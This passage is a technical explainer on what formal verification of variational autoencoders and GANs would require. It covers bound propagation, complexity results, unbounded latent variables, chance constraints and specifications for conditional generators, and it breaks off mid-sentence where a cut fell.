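# Verifying generative neural networks: what certifying variational autoencoders and GANs would require

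## What are VAEs and GANs, and what does verifying a neural network mean?

Verifying a trained neural network means proving mathematically that its outputs have a stated property for every input in a given set. Testing checks only the inputs that are tried, whereas a proof covers the whole set, even if it is infinite. Most verification methods come from work on classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks (GANs) instead turn random numbers into new images, sounds or signals that resemble their training examples.

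All these networks are built from the same kind of layer. A layer takes a vector of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights. Verification begins after training, when the weights are fixed, so the function being verified is fully known. Verifying it is difficult only because it is very large.

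### Variational autoencoders

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of an encoder network and a decoder network with a random sampling step between them. The encoder takes a data point y, such as an image, and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of a latent variable z, a vector usually much shorter than the image. The model then draws a random vector ε from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1 in every coordinate) and computes z = μ + σ·ε, coordinate by coordinate. The decoder maps z back to an image. Because all the randomness is in ε, z depends smoothly on μ and σ, so gradient-based training can adjust the encoder and decoder together.

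Training maximises, for each data point, the right-hand side of

log p(y) ≥ E[log p(y | z)] − KL(q(z | y) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z | y) is the Gaussian that the encoder outputs, and p(z) is the prior, a standard Gaussian. The first term on the right measures how probable the decoder makes the original image, averaged over z values drawn from q(z | y). The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z | y) is from the prior and penalises the encoder when the two differ. Ideally one would maximise the left-hand side directly, but computing it requires integrating over every possible z, which is intractable for a neural decoder.

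For Gaussians the penalty has a closed form, ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) per coordinate. The penalty is 0 for a coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 2 for one with μ = 2 and σ = 1. It keeps the codes of training images in the region where a standard Gaussian puts most of its mass. One can therefore generate a new image without the encoder by drawing z from the standard Gaussian and decoding it.

### Generative adversarial networks

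A GAN has no encoder. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator G, which maps random z to an output, against a discriminator D, which outputs the probability that its input came from the training data rather than from G. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Formally, the two networks play the game

min over G, max over D: E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

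with y drawn from the data and z from a fixed noise distribution. In practice training alternates between small updates to D and small updates to G.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for a fixed generator G, the best discriminator D is p_data / (p_data + p_g), where p_g is the distribution of G's outputs. The game reaches its optimum exactly when p_g equals p_data, and D then outputs ½ everywhere. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, so we can conclude little from it about any particular trained GAN. One known failure is collapse, in which G maps too many values of z to the same output.

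A GAN also gives no likelihood. We can draw as many samples as we like, but we have no formula for how probable the model makes a given image. The generated distribution is the distribution of outputs when z is drawn at random and passed through the generator G. The probability that an output falls in some set A is the probability that z is one of the values G maps into A. Even for a very simple generator, this distribution may have no ordinary density function. If G(z) = max(0, z) and z is a standard Gaussian, half of all draws give exactly 0 and the other half are spread over the positive numbers.

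The same definition applies to a VAE if we treat the decoder's output as a single image. Strictly, a decoder outputs the parameters of a distribution over images, such as a mean for each pixel, but people commonly take the mean as the image. *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the decoder as a deterministic function of z.

### Conditional models, and where people use them

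Users often want a particular kind of output rather than a random one. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, fed a class label to both the generator and the discriminator, so that the generator could produce a requested handwritten digit from the label and 100 random numbers. Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015), in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*, did the equivalent for VAEs. In one experiment, they gave an ordinary network and a conditional VAE a quarter of a handwritten digit to complete. The ordinary network, which produces a single answer for each input, often produced a blur, while the conditional VAE produced varied and more realistic completions, some of which changed a 3 into a 5.

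Both conditional models have the form f(x, z), where x is the conditioning input (the request) and z is the latent variable. In *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018) assume that z is standard Gaussian. They note that this still covers every other Gaussian, since shifting and rescaling a standard Gaussian can produce any of them. In Sohn and colleagues' model, the mean and spread of z may depend on x, in which case the network that computes them becomes part of f.

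Most people who use a VAE in 2026 do so unknowingly, through latent diffusion systems, of which Stable Diffusion is the best-known family. In these systems, the VAE's encoder compresses images into smaller arrays of latent values, a second model learns to generate such arrays, and the VAE's decoder turns them into pixels. The decoder's input therefore comes from the second model, not from a standard Gaussian. Developers often add a discriminator when they train these autoencoders, and they still use GANs for tasks such as image upscaling, where a single fast pass matters. Outside image generation, Xu and colleagues list uses of VAEs in language processing and wireless communication. Their main example is FIRE, which estimates how a radio channel distorts a signal and improved the signal-to-noise ratio by more than 10 decibels over methods without machine learning.

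### The verification problem for classifiers

A classifier f outputs one score for each class. Given a set X of inputs, a vector c and a number d, the standard verification problem asks whether

cᵀf(x) + d ≥ 0 for every x in X.

The set and the inequality together form a specification. A proof that a given trained network satisfies it is a certificate.

Local robustness is the usual example. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as δ-locally-robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. If the label is k, then the score of k must be at least as high as the score of every other class j, so f_k(x′) − f_j(x′) ≥ 0. For each j, the vector c has 1 in position k, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. A ten-class network needs nine such inequalities.

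Robustness became popular partly because it does not require a mathematical definition of the correct answer. As Albarghouthi (2021) observes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, no one can write down mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. Robustness only compares the network's output at one input with its output at nearby inputs, so a network can be perfectly robust and still give the wrong answer.

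Katz and colleagues tested their method on networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. At one test point they proved robustness for δ = 0.025 and found a counterexample for δ = 0.05. At another, the proof for δ = 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, about four hours. They also proved properties with more direct meaning, such as that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Such specifications require a bounded set of inputs and a desired behaviour that can be written as an inequality, and both are harder to define for a generator.

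### Soundness, completeness and hardness

A sound verifier never claims to have proved a false property. A complete verifier, given enough time, settles every query with either a proof or a genuine counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Useful incomplete verifiers are also sound, but they answer "unknown" only some of the time.

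Complete verification takes a lot of computation because the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for all cases would also give fast algorithms for many other problems where decades of work have found none. Katz and colleagues argued this by translating 3-SAT into a verification problem. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for some variables so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause is an "or" of three terms. A ReLU can compute an "or". If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 if any of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up one such expression for each clause, so asking whether the total can reach the number of clauses is the same as solving the 3-SAT problem.

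The original argument had a gap. Network inputs are real numbers, and the extra component meant to force them close to 0 or 1 let other values through. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired it with a component that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also showed that the problem remains hard for networks with a single layer and one output. They traced the difficulty to whether each ReLU is active (passing its input through) or inactive (outputting zero). Once these states are fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

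### Bound propagation by hand

Incomplete verifiers avoid the combinations by computing ranges. Bound propagation goes through the network layer by layer and bounds the values each neuron can take, using either an interval or a pair of linear functions. The simplest version uses intervals. For a weighted sum, it multiplies each interval by its weight, swapping the ends when the weight is negative, and adds the results. For an increasing function such as ReLU, it applies the function to both ends.

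Take a network with one input z between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(z)
- h₂ = ReLU(−z)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The inputs to both ReLUs lie in [−1, 1], since negation maps this interval to itself. After the ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 1], so the sum rule puts y in [0, 2]. This bound is sound because y never leaves [0, 2], but it is twice as wide as the true range, since the network computes |z|, which stays in [0, 1]. For y to reach 2, h₁ and h₂ would both have to equal 1, which would require z to be 1 and −1 at once.

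The error arises because an interval gives the range of a quantity but not how it varies with other quantities. For example, if z lies in [−1, 1], then −z also has the interval [−1, 1], and adding the two intervals gives [−2, 2] for z − z, although z − z is always 0. In a deep network, every layer mixes quantities that depend on the same inputs, so these errors can accumulate.

Carrying formulas forward instead of bare numbers recovers much of the loss. Albarghouthi describes one way to do it, the zonotope, which writes every quantity as a linear expression in shared variables, so that z − z cancels to 0. A ReLU is not linear, so the method encloses it between two parallel lines. On [−1, 1] those lines give

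z/2 ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + ½, and likewise −z/2 ≤ ReLU(−z) ≤ −z/2 + ½.

Adding the two cancels the z terms and gives y the range [0, 1], which is exact. The cancellation is partly due to the symmetry of the example. For h₁ alone, the same lines allow values down to −½, while plain intervals correctly give 0 as the minimum. Widely used methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly propagate linear bounds in a similar way and are still incomplete.

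### Branch and bound, and exact solvers

When bounds are too loose to decide a query, the verifier can split the problem into pieces and check each one. Suppose the specification for the small network is y ≤ 1.5 and the verifier uses only interval bounds. These give y the range [0, 2], which is inconclusive. If the verifier splits the input at zero, h₂ is always 0 for z in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. The other half gives the same range for y. Both halves satisfy the specification, so the whole input range does. Now suppose the specification is y ≤ 0.5, which is false. Repeated halving reaches the piece [0.75, 1], where y is at least 0.75, so every input in that piece is a counterexample.

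This is branch and bound, as described in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024). The verifier picks a piece and bounds it, discards it if the property holds throughout, stops if the property fails throughout, and otherwise splits it. The paper notes that even plain interval bounds give a complete verifier when combined with repeated halving of the input box. Halving scales badly with the number of inputs, since cutting each of 100 inputs once produces 2¹⁰⁰ boxes. The alternative is to split on an unstable ReLU, one whose input can have either sign, and treat the active and inactive cases separately. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that such a split may not tighten linear bounds by itself, because the method bounds each neuron independently. The β-CROWN refinement therefore adds the split condition to the bound as a penalty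 with an adjustable weight.

Exact solvers start from the other end and encode the whole network as constraints. Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU a variable s that must be 0 or 1. If a is the ReLU's input, known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, and h is its output, four inequalities suffice:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u·s, h ≤ a − l·(1 − s).

Setting s = 1 forces h = a, and setting s = 0 forces h = 0. Bound propagation computes the bounds l and u. If they show that a ReLU's input never changes sign, the solver doesn't need s for that neuron. Research continues on reducing the number of these binary variables, as in *SART* (2026).

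Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which search for values that satisfy logical combinations of arithmetic constraints, can also enumerate ReLU cases. The Reluplex algorithm of Katz and colleagues temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to have values that don't match, then adjusts them, and splits into cases only after repeated adjustments fail. With a four-hour limit, it solved all eight simple queries about the collision-avoidance networks, while the general-purpose SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none.

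Semidefinite relaxation is also an incomplete method, but its bounds capture more than linear bounds do because they account for how pairs of neurons vary together. The equation h = max(0, a) is equivalent to h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h² = h·a. The method replaces each product of two neuron values with a new unknown, arranges these unknowns in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. Every matrix of true products meets this condition, but so do some other matrices. The matrix needs an entry for every pair of neurons, so large networks quickly exhaust the available memory.

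In current practice, these families overlap. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats both SMT-based solvers and the newer tools that run on GPUs as forms of branch and bound. The tool α,β-CROWN won the 2026 contest reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and adds mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

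A verifier that is sound in theory can be unsound when run on a computer, because the proofs assume exact real arithmetic and computers round. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their floating-point implementation did not guarantee soundness, even though it checked for accumulated error. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) cites an attack that exploits numerical errors in a mixed-integer solver, and notes that sound verifiers based on bound propagation do not have that particular weakness.

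## Why are methods built for classifiers hard to extend to generators?

A generator uses the same weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions as a classifier, so existing verifiers can bound its outputs without modification. Seven obstacles make it hard to turn those bounds into a useful certificate. Some are fundamental, because the question used to verify classifiers has no useful answer for a generator, no matter how fast the computer. Others are engineering problems, where the question makes sense but current algorithms are too slow or produce bounds that are too loose. Several of the engineering problems also affect large classifiers.

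### A generated image has no correct label

A robustness specification for a classifier starts from a labelled test image and requires the label to stay the same nearby. A generator's input is a random latent vector, and nobody has recorded which face or digit it should produce, so there is no label to preserve. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, observe that the properties of generative models are harder to identify and formalise than those of classifiers. They suggest reinterpreting robustness to mean that nearby inputs produce similar content. This is easy to write as an inequality, but a generator that produces the same grey square for every latent vector satisfies it, and a good generator has to produce different images as the vector changes.

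In a conditional generator, the request supplies part of the missing label. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of GANs that generate a car camera's view of another vehicle at a requested distance. No simple formula computes the distance from pixels, so the benchmark's designers connected each generator to its discriminator, which also estimates the distance. The verifier must prove that, for small ranges of the requested distance and four noise values, the estimate stays within a slightly wider range around the requested distance.

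The discriminator serves here as a judge network, which decides whether the generator's output is acceptable. Together, the two networks output only a few numbers, so methods built for classifiers apply directly to the combined network. However, the proof covers only the discriminator's estimate of the distance. If the generator draws the vehicle too close and the discriminator's estimate has an offsetting error, the specification still holds. This is an obstacle of principle, because someone has to define an acceptable image before a verifier can check for one.

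### Latent variables are unbounded

A classifier's specification covers a bounded set of inputs, such as all images within δ of a photograph, but a generator's Gaussian latent variable can take any value. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.5 + 0.1z, where z is the latent variable and 1 means white. The specification "brightness never exceeds 1" is false because every z above 5 violates it, even though such a z occurs only about once in 3.5 million draws. Many decoders end with a function that squeezes each pixel into the range from 0 to 1. The specification is then true for every z, but only because of that function, so it would also be true of an untrained decoder.

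Dvijotham and colleagues note that extreme latent values can produce garbage, so a worst case over all latent values is inherently meaningless or trivial. One can either allow a small probability of violation, which is called a chance constraint, or restrict the proof to a region of the latent space, such as a box.

The box is the usual choice because bound propagation starts from one interval per input, but it fits a Gaussian badly in many dimensions. Each coordinate of a standard Gaussian independently lies between −3 and 3 with probability 0.9973, so a box with those bounds contains 0.9973ⁿ of the probability in n dimensions.

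| Latent dimensions | Probability inside ±3 | Half-width needed for 99% | Distance from centre to corner of the 99% box | Typical distance of a sample from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.9% | 3.0 | 6 | 2 |
| 100 | 76% | 3.9 | 39 | 10 |
| 512 | 25% | 4.3 | 97 | 23 |

The sides of the box need to grow only slightly to hold 99% of samples, but the corners move far away from the samples. In 100 dimensions, more than 99% of samples lie between 8 and 12 from the centre, whereas a uniformly random point in the 99% box is typically about 22 away. Nearly all of the box's volume is therefore where samples almost never fall. GAN training draws z from the same Gaussian, so it does almost nothing to make outputs look right in those regions. A property can therefore hold for every image sampled in practice and still fail somewhere in the box.

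A first-layer neuron that adds up all 100 latent values, each with weight 0.1, shows the effect on the bounds. Its value is a standard Gaussian and lies within ±2.6 in 99% of draws, but over the 99% box it can reach ±39. A ball of radius 11.7 also holds 99% of the probability and limits the neuron to ±11.7, which is still more than four times as wide as the ±2.6 range. A verifier can reduce the loss from using a box by choosing other shapes or by splitting the box and discarding improbable pieces, but no bounded region holds all the probability.

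### Computing a probability is a counting problem

If a specification allows some violations, the verifier has to determine how probable they are. This means integrating the Gaussian density over the set of all z that produce violations, and the boundary of that set depends on the whole network. Dvijotham and colleagues note that this calculation is intractable even for a single fixed conditioning input.

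Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, give a small example with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, where the property to verify is that the output is never negative. At the input (1, 0) the output is −5, so an ordinary verifier can stop there and report a violation. To find out how common violations are, their exact algorithm keeps dividing the input square until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It runs a verifier up to twice on each piece, to check whether the piece contains a violation and whether it contains a safe point. With inputs rounded to two decimals, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs violate the property.

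Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violating inputs is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that count solutions when any proposed solution is quick to check. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because the count shows whether there are any, and it can be much harder. If every clause of a logical formula has only two terms, a computer can quickly decide whether some assignment satisfies them all, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the satisfying assignments is #P-complete. Marzari and colleagues' proof reuses the translation from 3-SAT described in the previous section. Each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting violations also counts assignments.

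For a generator with Gaussian latents, the link between counting and probability is especially direct. Each latent coordinate is positive with probability ½, so its sign can stand for true or false. A steep ramp made of two ReLUs converts the coordinate to 1 or 0, except in a thin strip around zero, and further ReLUs check the clauses. Drawing n latent values picks one of the 2ⁿ assignments at random, so the probability that every clause is satisfied is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, with a small error from the strips. That fraction is 7/8 for the single clause "q₁ or q₂ or q₃". If the strips are thin enough, multiplying a precisely computed probability by 2ⁿ and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the count.

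The hardness therefore comes from the required precision. Sampling easily gives an estimate that is probably within one percentage point, but it doesn't give a proof. Getting within a fixed percentage of the true value is much harder when that value may be tiny. Baluta, Shen and colleagues had already proved #P-hardness for networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (2019). Their proof also implies that no efficient randomised method can guarantee such relative accuracy for these networks unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, and most researchers believe they are not. A method with this guarantee would have to distinguish a probability of zero from one of 1/2ⁿ, which would settle whether the formula has a solution.

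All of this applies to other networks too. Marzari and colleagues ran their experiments on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the hardness result to networks that process sequences. But users of classifiers can often do without probabilities, while a generator's unbounded latents make them hard to avoid.

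A certificate also rarely needs the exact probability. To prove that violations have probability at most 1%, any proved upper bound below 1% is enough. Boetius and colleagues point out that #P-hardness does not determine which problems are solvable in practice, and recent methods aim for bounds. For example, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. No very fast algorithm can compute exact probabilities for arbitrary networks unless such algorithms exist for all counting problems of this kind, but computing useful bounds for a particular generator is an engineering problem.

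### A GAN has no density, and an encoder has infinitely many

A GAN provides no formula for how probable an image is. If 100 latent values determine a 64 × 64 image with three colour channels, the possible images form a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a 12,288-dimensional space. That surface has zero volume, so there is no ordinary probability density over images.

A verifier doesn't need the density of a GAN's outputs unless the specification refers to it, because the verifier can work entirely in latent space, where the density of z is known exactly. The same approach works for a VAE decoder. A specification would refer to the output density if, for example, it required the generator to match the distribution of real images. The discriminator is then only a partial substitute for the missing density. An ideal discriminator would give the ratio of the generated and real image densities,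 but a trained one isn't guaranteed to be close to the ideal.

VAEs have a further complication when the specification includes the encoder. The model samples z, so even a single image leads to a distribution of reconstructions. A robustness specification covers a set of slightly altered images, and each can lead to a different distribution. Xu and colleagues identify this possibly infinite set of output distributions as the key difficulty in training VAEs with guarantees, and add that even one of them may lack a usable formula.

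The infinite set of Gaussians at the latent layer is manageable. Suppose ordinary bound propagation shows that, for one latent coordinate, the altered images give means between −0.2 and 0.2 and standard deviations between 0.5 and 0.6. Those intervals include every Gaussian the encoder can output for that coordinate from these images, plus some it cannot. The rest of the proof can then treat them all together, so the infinite set is an engineering obstacle. It does not arise for a GAN, or for a VAE decoder that receives z directly from a standard Gaussian.

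### The set of generated images is not convex

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Boxes, zonotopes and sets described by linear bounds are all convex. If a verifier encloses the generated images in a convex set, the set must also contain every pixel-by-pixel average of two generated images. Those averages are often images that the generator never makes.

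Consider a generator of two-pixel images with one latent value z between −1 and 1:

G(z) = (ReLU(−z), ReLU(z)).

Suppose a generator maps a number z to a two-pixel image. It produces (1, 0) at z = −1, fades to black at z = 0, and reaches (0, 1) at z = 1, with at most one pixel lit at any z. Every convex set that contains the two end images also contains their average, (½, ½), which the generator can't produce because both pixels are half lit.

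This does no harm when the specification is a linear inequality such as y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, which holds on the images' convex hull (the smallest convex set containing them) exactly when it holds on the images themselves. Problems arise when a nonlinear judge network follows the generator. For example, suppose the judge computes the smaller of the two brightnesses, as y₁ − ReLU(y₁ − y₂), and the specification requires the result to be at most ¼. Every generated image scores 0, but the average scores ½, so a verifier that passes only a convex set from the generator to the judge cannot prove the specification, however tight that set is.

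Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, found this failure in practice. They encoded two images, took the straight line between their latent codes, and decoded every point on it. They sought bounds on the fraction of the line for which a second network still detected the same attributes. On 100 pairs of handwritten digits, two zonotope methods proved nothing. An exact method, which follows the line through the network and splits it wherever a ReLU changes state, succeeded on the same pairs. On larger networks for faces, the exact method often ran out of memory, so they developed ApproxLine, which replaces some of the pieces with boxes.

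Splitting the latent region removes much of the problem that Mirman and colleagues present as a limit of convex relaxation. In the two-pixel example, a verifier that splits at z = 0 gets two straight segments, each of which is convex and satisfies the specification. Non-convexity is therefore an engineering obstacle, and the computation needed to overcome it depends on the number of splits. Mirman and colleagues observe that the number of line segments is not a significant concern in classifiers, whereas better generators produce more of them. Sets of values inside a classifier can also be non-convex, but its input region is usually a small neighbourhood of one image, where fewer ReLUs change state.

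### Decoders widen from few numbers to many

A decoder that turns 100 latent values into 12,288 pixel values computes many quantities that vary together, because they all depend on the same 100 inputs. Interval bounds lose these dependencies, as in the earlier example of the network that computes |z|.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out the loss for networks without nonlinear functions. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and inputs that vary by ±ε, the outputs vary by

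|W₂W₁|ε in reality, and by |W₂||W₁|ε according to interval bounds,

where the bars replace each entry of a matrix by its absolute value and ε is a vector with one entry per input. In reality, positive and negative terms partly cancel before one takes the absolute value. Interval bounds take absolute values first, so nothing cancels. If the weights are randomly +1 or −1 and the hidden layer has n neurons, each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of n such signs and typically has size about √n. The corresponding entry of |W₂||W₁| is n. The bounds are then about 10 times too wide for 100 hidden neurons and 100 times too wide for 10,000.

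More generally, Mao and colleagues proved that in randomly initialised networks of this kind, the ratio of the true width to the interval width falls polynomially with the number of neurons per layer and exponentially with the number of layers. Their experiments on ReLU classifiers agreed with the theory. Loose bounds in wide, deep networks are therefore an engineering obstacle for large classifiers as well as generators. Including a network's interval bounds in its training loss makes them much tighter but reduces accuracy.

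Having few latent values also makes some parts of verification easier. Methods based on linear bounds can express thousands of pixels as formulas in the same few latents, which preserves many of the dependencies. Splitting the inputs takes less computation, since halving each of five inputs once gives only 32 boxes.

### How much of the difficulty is due to size?

Dolcetti and colleagues complain that verified models are not real models, since the benchmarks they consider have at most a few million parameters while large language models can have hundreds of billions. That gap affects classifiers and generators alike. The 2026 contest results that Ladner and colleagues report allow a rough comparison between the two:

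| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANs that draw a vehicle at a given distance | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 (95.2%) |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 (80.0%) |

The largest of these GANs has about 18 times as many parameters as the largest classifier, yet the best tools solved a larger share of the GAN problems. Parameter count alone therefore does not explain what makes verification hard, and the GANs were probably much easier to verify because they have only five inputs. The comparison is imperfect because the designers of each benchmark choose their own problems and time limits. Also, 12 of the 20 solved GAN problems ended in a counterexample, and only 8 in a proof.

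The benchmark also avoids the obstacles most specific to generators. It uses a discriminator to define a correct image, and it limits the four noise values to small ranges, so the latents are bounded and there is no need to compute a probability. Verifying a much smaller generator would still involve unbounded latents and a probability computation if it had 100 Gaussian latents and the specification were meant to cover 99% of its outputs.

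## Which properties of generated output can be specified?

Suppose a conditional generator f(x, z) is given x = 20 and should draw a car 20 metres from the camera. The latent variable z determines everything else, such as the car's colour and the weather. A specification can constrain each image separately, the relationship between images made from related inputs, or the whole generated distribution. The properties below are in roughly that order, and the later ones are generally harder to prove.

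Specifying most of these properties requires a number measured from the image. Let r(x, z) be the distance in metres that a judge network estimates from the image f(x, z). For now, we assume that this estimate is correct.

### Every latent value in a region

The simplest specification covers one request and a latent region Z:

19 ≤ r(20, z) ≤ 21 for every z in Z.

Mirman and colleagues write such properties as set inclusions, in which the network must map every member of an input set into a set of acceptable outputs. Inclusions can be chained. If one proof shows that the generator maps Z into some set of images, and another shows that the judge maps that whole set to estimates between 19 and 21, the two proofs together prove the specification.

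Some properties of generated output can be specified without a judge because they are inequalities on the outputs. Examples are "no pixel in the top row is darker than 0.2" and a limit on the amplitude of a generated radio signal. Few such formulas describe what a user wants from a picture of a car.

The specification does not constrain latent values outside Z. But if Z holds 99% of the latent probability, a proof over Z also shows that a random draw fails at most 1% of the time.

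### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits the failure probability directly. Dvijotham and colleagues define it as

P[cᵀf(x, z) + d ≥ 0] ≤ ε for every x in X,

where the probability is over z, and X is the set of requests covered. The inequality inside the brackets describes a failure, whereas in the classifier specification it described the desired behaviour. If the property needs a judge, f stands for the generator and judge combined.

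Dvijotham and colleagues give three cases, and the height of the car in the image illustrates all of them. Let h(x, z) be that height in pixels. In a simple camera, apparent height is inversely proportional to distance, so if a typical car is 30 pixels tall at 20 metres, it is 60 pixels tall at 10 metres and 20 pixels tall at 30 metres.

- **Boundedness:** P[h(20, z) > 40] ≤ ε. The car is rarely too tall for its distance.
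- **Monotonicity:** P[h(x₂, z) > h(x₁, z)] ≤ ε for every pair x₁ < x₂ in X. Moving the car away rarely makes it taller.
- **Midpoint convexity:** P[h((x₁ + x₂)/2, z) > (h(x₁, z) + h(x₂, z))/2] ≤ ε for every pair in X. At 10 and 30 metres the average height is 40 pixels, and the height at the midpoint should not exceed it.

The original convexity formula has its sign reversed, so it describes concave functions. The version above corrects this. Dvijotham and colleagues had a different application in mind, networks that predict a whole curve from a few known points. A cumulative probability curve, for example, must stay between 0 and 1 and never decrease.

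The last two cases compare several outputs, but they fit the same formula. One runs two or three copies of the network side by side, stacks their outputs into one vector, and chooses c to take the required difference. For monotonicity here, c is (−1, 1). All copies receive the same z, so the images show the same car at different distances. If each image had its own z, the property would be unreasonable, because a van at 30 metres can look taller than a sports car at 25.

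### The order of the quantifiers

"The generator fails at most 0.1% of the time" could mean any of three things:

- P[failure] ≤ 0.1%, with both x and z random
- for every x, P[failure at x] ≤ 0.1%, with only z random
- P[failure at some x] ≤ 0.1%, with only z random.

Suppose users request each of 1,000 distances equally often. The three generators below have the same average failure rate but differ in the other two respects.

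| Behaviour of the generator | Average failure rate | Failure rate at the worst distance | Probability that z fails at some distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always fails at 20 metres and never elsewhere | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Each z fails at exactly one distance, spread evenly over the 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| It fails at every distance for 0.1% of draws of z, and never otherwise | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

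A certificate for the average failure rate would accept the generator that cannot draw a car at 20 metres. It would also become invalid if usage changed. If half of all requests were for 20 metres, the failure rate would rise to 50%. The chance constraint of Dvijotham and colleagues requires a low failure probability for every x, so it rejects this generator.

Putting "for every x" inside the probability is stricter still. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) discusses this choice for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random. It favors the weaker version, with "for every x" outside, because users average predictions over many draws of the weights. For a generator, the choice depends on how people use z. If each image gets a fresh z, the weaker version is enough. If someone fixes z and varies the distance to make a video of an approaching car, one bad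 frame spoils the video, and only the stricter version limits how often that happens.

The chance constraint for monotonicity likewise limits the failure probability for each pair of distances separately, so it doesn't show that most draws of z give heights that fall steadily over the whole range. Ten distances form nine neighbouring pairs, so if each pair has a failure probability of at most 1%, at least 91% of draws have all ten heights in the right order. With thousands of distances, the 1% limits add up to more than 100%, so this argument gives no guarantee.

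### How the output responds to its inputs

**Agreement with the request** means that the estimated distance is close to the requested one:

|r(x, z) − x| ≤ 0.5 for every x in [19.5, 20.5] and every z in Z.

In the contest benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the range allowed for the estimate doesn't change with the request. If requests could range from 19.5 to 20.5 metres and estimates from 19 to 21 metres, the specification would allow an estimate of 21 metres for a request of 19.5, an error of 1.5 metres. The version above limits the error to 0.5 metres for every request.

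In practice, specification formats have limited which properties people can specify. According to Ladner and colleagues, the contest's older format could not express properties that use the same network several times. The designers of one benchmark needed the output limits to depend on the input, so they added a connection that copies the inputs to the outputs. A new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks in one specification.

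**Smooth response** limits how fast the output changes with the request:

|r(x₁, z) − r(x₂, z)| ≤ 1.2·|x₁ − x₂| for every x₁ and x₂ in X and every z in Z.

The number 1.2 is an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant. A generator that ignores the request also satisfies this bound, because the estimate for its output never changes. A lower limit excludes such a generator, for example by requiring the estimate to rise by at least 0.8 metres for each extra metre requested. Another option is to measure the change in pixels, which removes the need for a judge but penalises harmless changes, such as a car moving sideways by one pixel.

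**Disentanglement** means that changing one aspect of the latent variable changes one attribute of the image and leaves the others alone. Suppose that adding a vector m to z changes the car's paint from white to red. The distance should then stay the same:

|r(20, z + t·m) − r(20, z)| ≤ 0.5 for every t between 0 and 1.

Dvijotham and colleagues left this property for future work, and Mirman and colleagues tested a version of it on faces. From training images they computed a latent vector that adds a moustache, then moved one photograph's latent code along it. They used a judge network to check the decoded images for 40 attributes. They proved that 30 of the 40, including "bald" and "young", stayed the same along the entire path, and that "no beard" stayed the same for between 83.522% and 83.528% of it. This result covers one face and one direction. Showing that the decoder is disentangled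 in general would require the same result for every starting point in a latent region, and a reliable judge for every attribute.

### Properties of the whole distribution

A generator that draws the same flawless car for every z satisfies every specification so far. To require variety, a specification must refer to the generated distribution itself. Berrada and colleagues give a general form for this:

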